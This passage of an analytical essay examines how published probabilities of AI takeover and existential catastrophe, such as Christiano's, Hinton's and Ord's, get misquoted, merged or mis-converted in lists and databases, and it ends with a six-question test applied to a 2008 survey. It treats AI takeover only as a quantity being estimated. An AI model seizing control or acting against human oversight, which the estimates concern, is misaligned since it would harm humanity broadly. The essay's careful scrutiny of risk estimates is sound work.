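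Takeover's share depends heavily on how the large residual categories are classified. If every "other" scenario in the survey were a form of takeover, takeover's share would be 74%. Christiano's 15% for ruin "in some other way" excludes AI takeover as he defines it, but it may include futures that someone else would call a gradual takeover. Counting all of it as takeover would raise the share from 48% to 80% (37 / 46).

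Christiano's share also changes considerably if he is wrong about takeover alone. Suppose the other 24 points of his total stay the same:

- With takeover at 11%, half his estimate, its share is 31% (11 / 35).
- With takeover at 44%, twice his estimate, its share is 65% (44 / 68).

His estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a share of one third from one of two thirds.

### How Christiano's 46% became 50% for extinction

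Most readers see these estimates in lists of famous people with one number each. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites such a list from Wikipedia and describes its entries as the probabilities that experts give to "human extinction from losing control of ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Christiano's entry is 50%.

His closest estimate to that event is an 11% chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover, and even this includes cases in which billions survive. The 50% is evidently his 46% estimate for an irreversibly ruined future, rounded up.

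Two other figures that Amadori and colleagues quote don't fit their description either. One is Amodei's 10–25%, which they list under loss of control even though they note that it includes intentional misuse.

The paper gives 50% for Hinton, from an interview in which he was asked whether he was optimistic about finding a good way forward for humanity and answered that he was "kind of 50-50". But humanity could fail to find a good way forward without dying out. Elsewhere, the paper cites his estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades. That estimate matches the event the paper describes much more closely.

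Articles have also attributed different numbers to Christiano. A list from March 2023 gives his estimate as 10–20%. The following month he told the Bankless podcast there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai reported the full range in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, but the headline gives only the upper end.

A copy of the online explainer *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* lists his estimates for takeover, mass death and a ruined future separately, but gives the last as 55% instead of 46%. Someone who saw 20% in one place and 50% in another might think he had become much more pessimistic, even though the numbers are for different events.

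### What the list looks like now

By late 2026, the Wikipedia list had an introduction explaining that the predictions differ in the exact outcomes they cover. A note to Christiano's entry quotes his definition of a ruined future and gives his estimates of about 20% each for extinction and takeover, which partly overlap. The note restores much of his breakdown, although it replaces his phrase "most humans die" with "human extinction". The main column still lists only the 50%.

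Ord's 10% in the same column is for unaligned AI. If that means roughly the same as AI takeover, the comparable figure from Christiano is 22%, about twice Ord's, rather than the one in this column, which is five times Ord's. Even then, the two estimates cover different time horizons.

Other entries have similar problems, some of which only the notes or references reveal:

- Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has 50%. This is conditional on someone creating artificial superintelligence.
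- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has more than 10%. His figure is for human extinction within ten years.
- The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has 5–50%, depending on the definition of doom. He includes any way in which humans doom themselves if AI helps to cause it.
- Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, has 10–90%. In the cited essay he said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of takeover, in a scenario where powerful AI arrives soon, below 10% or above 90%. He was describing which views he found reasonable, not giving a forecast.
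- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has 5–50% with a date of May 2025. The interview is from 2011, and the 2025 date is when an editor retrieved it.
- Amodei's 10–25% has the date of the September 2025 event at which he said 25%. The entry combines an earlier answer with a later date.

An average of this column would have no clear meaning because it would mix conditional with unconditional estimates, estimates of takeover with estimates covering all routes, and forecasts made 15 years apart.

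### Databases that record the event

Michael Aird, who blogs as MichaelA and questioned what Ord's 10% covers, introduced a more careful kind of list in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020). Anyone can add to the spreadsheet, but Aird reviews the entries, according to CSER, a University of Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

The copy from May 2020 has separate columns for who made an estimate, when, and what exactly they were estimating. Aird also puts conditional estimates on a different sheet and notes where a source is unclear. These columns reveal differences that a single column of percentages would hide:

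| Estimator | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 |
| Christiano, 2019 | 10% | How much failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future |
| James Fodor, 2020 | 0.05% | Existential risk from unaligned AI over 100 years, without misuse |
| Shlegeris, 2020 | 50% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI |

Ord and Christiano both give 10%, but Christiano's figure is a loss of expected value, not the probability of an event. It could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. Comparing it with the 22% probability of takeover he gave in 2023 therefore doesn't show whether he changed his mind.

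Recording the event doesn't stop people from combining unlike estimates. The 2020 copy also contains an average of eight estimates of total risk, converted to a common period of a century. The philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least 30% for extinction over five centuries, for example, becomes 6.9% per century:

1 − (1 − 0.30)^(1/5) ≈ 0.069

This conversion assumes that the risk is the same in every century. It would badly misrepresent Christiano's view of AI takeover, because he expects almost all of the danger within ten years of powerful AI. The eight results range from 1.25% to 51%. Their mean is 18.2%, though it is unclear who added that average. Some of the results are for extinction, two are for any existential catastrophe, and the highest is for the end of our present civilization.

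A machine-readable version of the database shows how software can make matters worse. It converts every entry into a forecast of "yes" or "no", with these results:

- Christiano's 10% loss of expected value becomes a 1% chance of "yes".
- An estimate of 0.1–1% by the researcher Ben Garfinkel becomes 5.5%, ten times the midpoint of his range.
- An estimate of 33–50% by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn becomes a probability of 4,150%.

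The last error is obvious, but the other two look like ordinary estimates, and a reader could find them only by checking the original entries.

In the May 2023 version of his database, Aird warns that most estimates within a category are not of exactly the same thing. He also doubts that they are very independent, because many of the people who gave them had probably seen one another's numbers or discussed the subject together. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* draws heavily on Aird's database, so finding the same number in both does not confirm it.

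### A test for a new breakdown

Six questions are enough to find most of these problems. As an example, take a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, whose median answers are in Aird's database. They gave human extinction before 2100 a probability of 19%. Seven of the causes they considered had these medians:

| Cause of extinction | Median |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
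| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |

1. **Do all the figures refer to the same outcome?** Yes, human extinction. A future in which AI rules over survivors doesn't count.
2. **Do they have the same horizon and conditions?** Probably. Aird records 2100 for every figure, but notes that an earlier review said the questions about individual causes had no time limit. He thinks the review is wrong but isn't certain, so a careful reader would check the original questionnaire.
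3. **Did the same people give every figure?** They belonged to the same group, but the figures are medians, which need not add up.
4. **Where does a catastrophe with two causes go?** The database gives no rule. If a superintelligent AI system killed everyone with nanotechnology weapons, the case could count under either heading or both.
5. **Is there a category for everything else?** There is none among these entries.
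6. **Do the parts give the total?** No. They add up to about 13.6%, which is 5.4 percentage points below the total. Causes outside the seven could explain the gap, and so could the use of medians.

Dividing 5% by 19% suggests that superintelligent AI accounted for about 26% of the extinction risk. This figure is rough because the estimates are medians and there was no rule for classifying mixed cases. If half of the 5% for nanotechnology weapons also involved superintelligent AI, and participants had not already counted those cases under AI, AI's share would be about 39% (7.5 / 19).

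The conference survey's 26% for "superintelligent AI" can't be compared with Christiano's 55% for takeover's share of mass deaths. The survey's total covers extinction from any cause, while his covers deaths connected with the arrival of powerful AI. The survey's category could also include a system that kills everyone on human orders, so it doesn't give a share for takeover.
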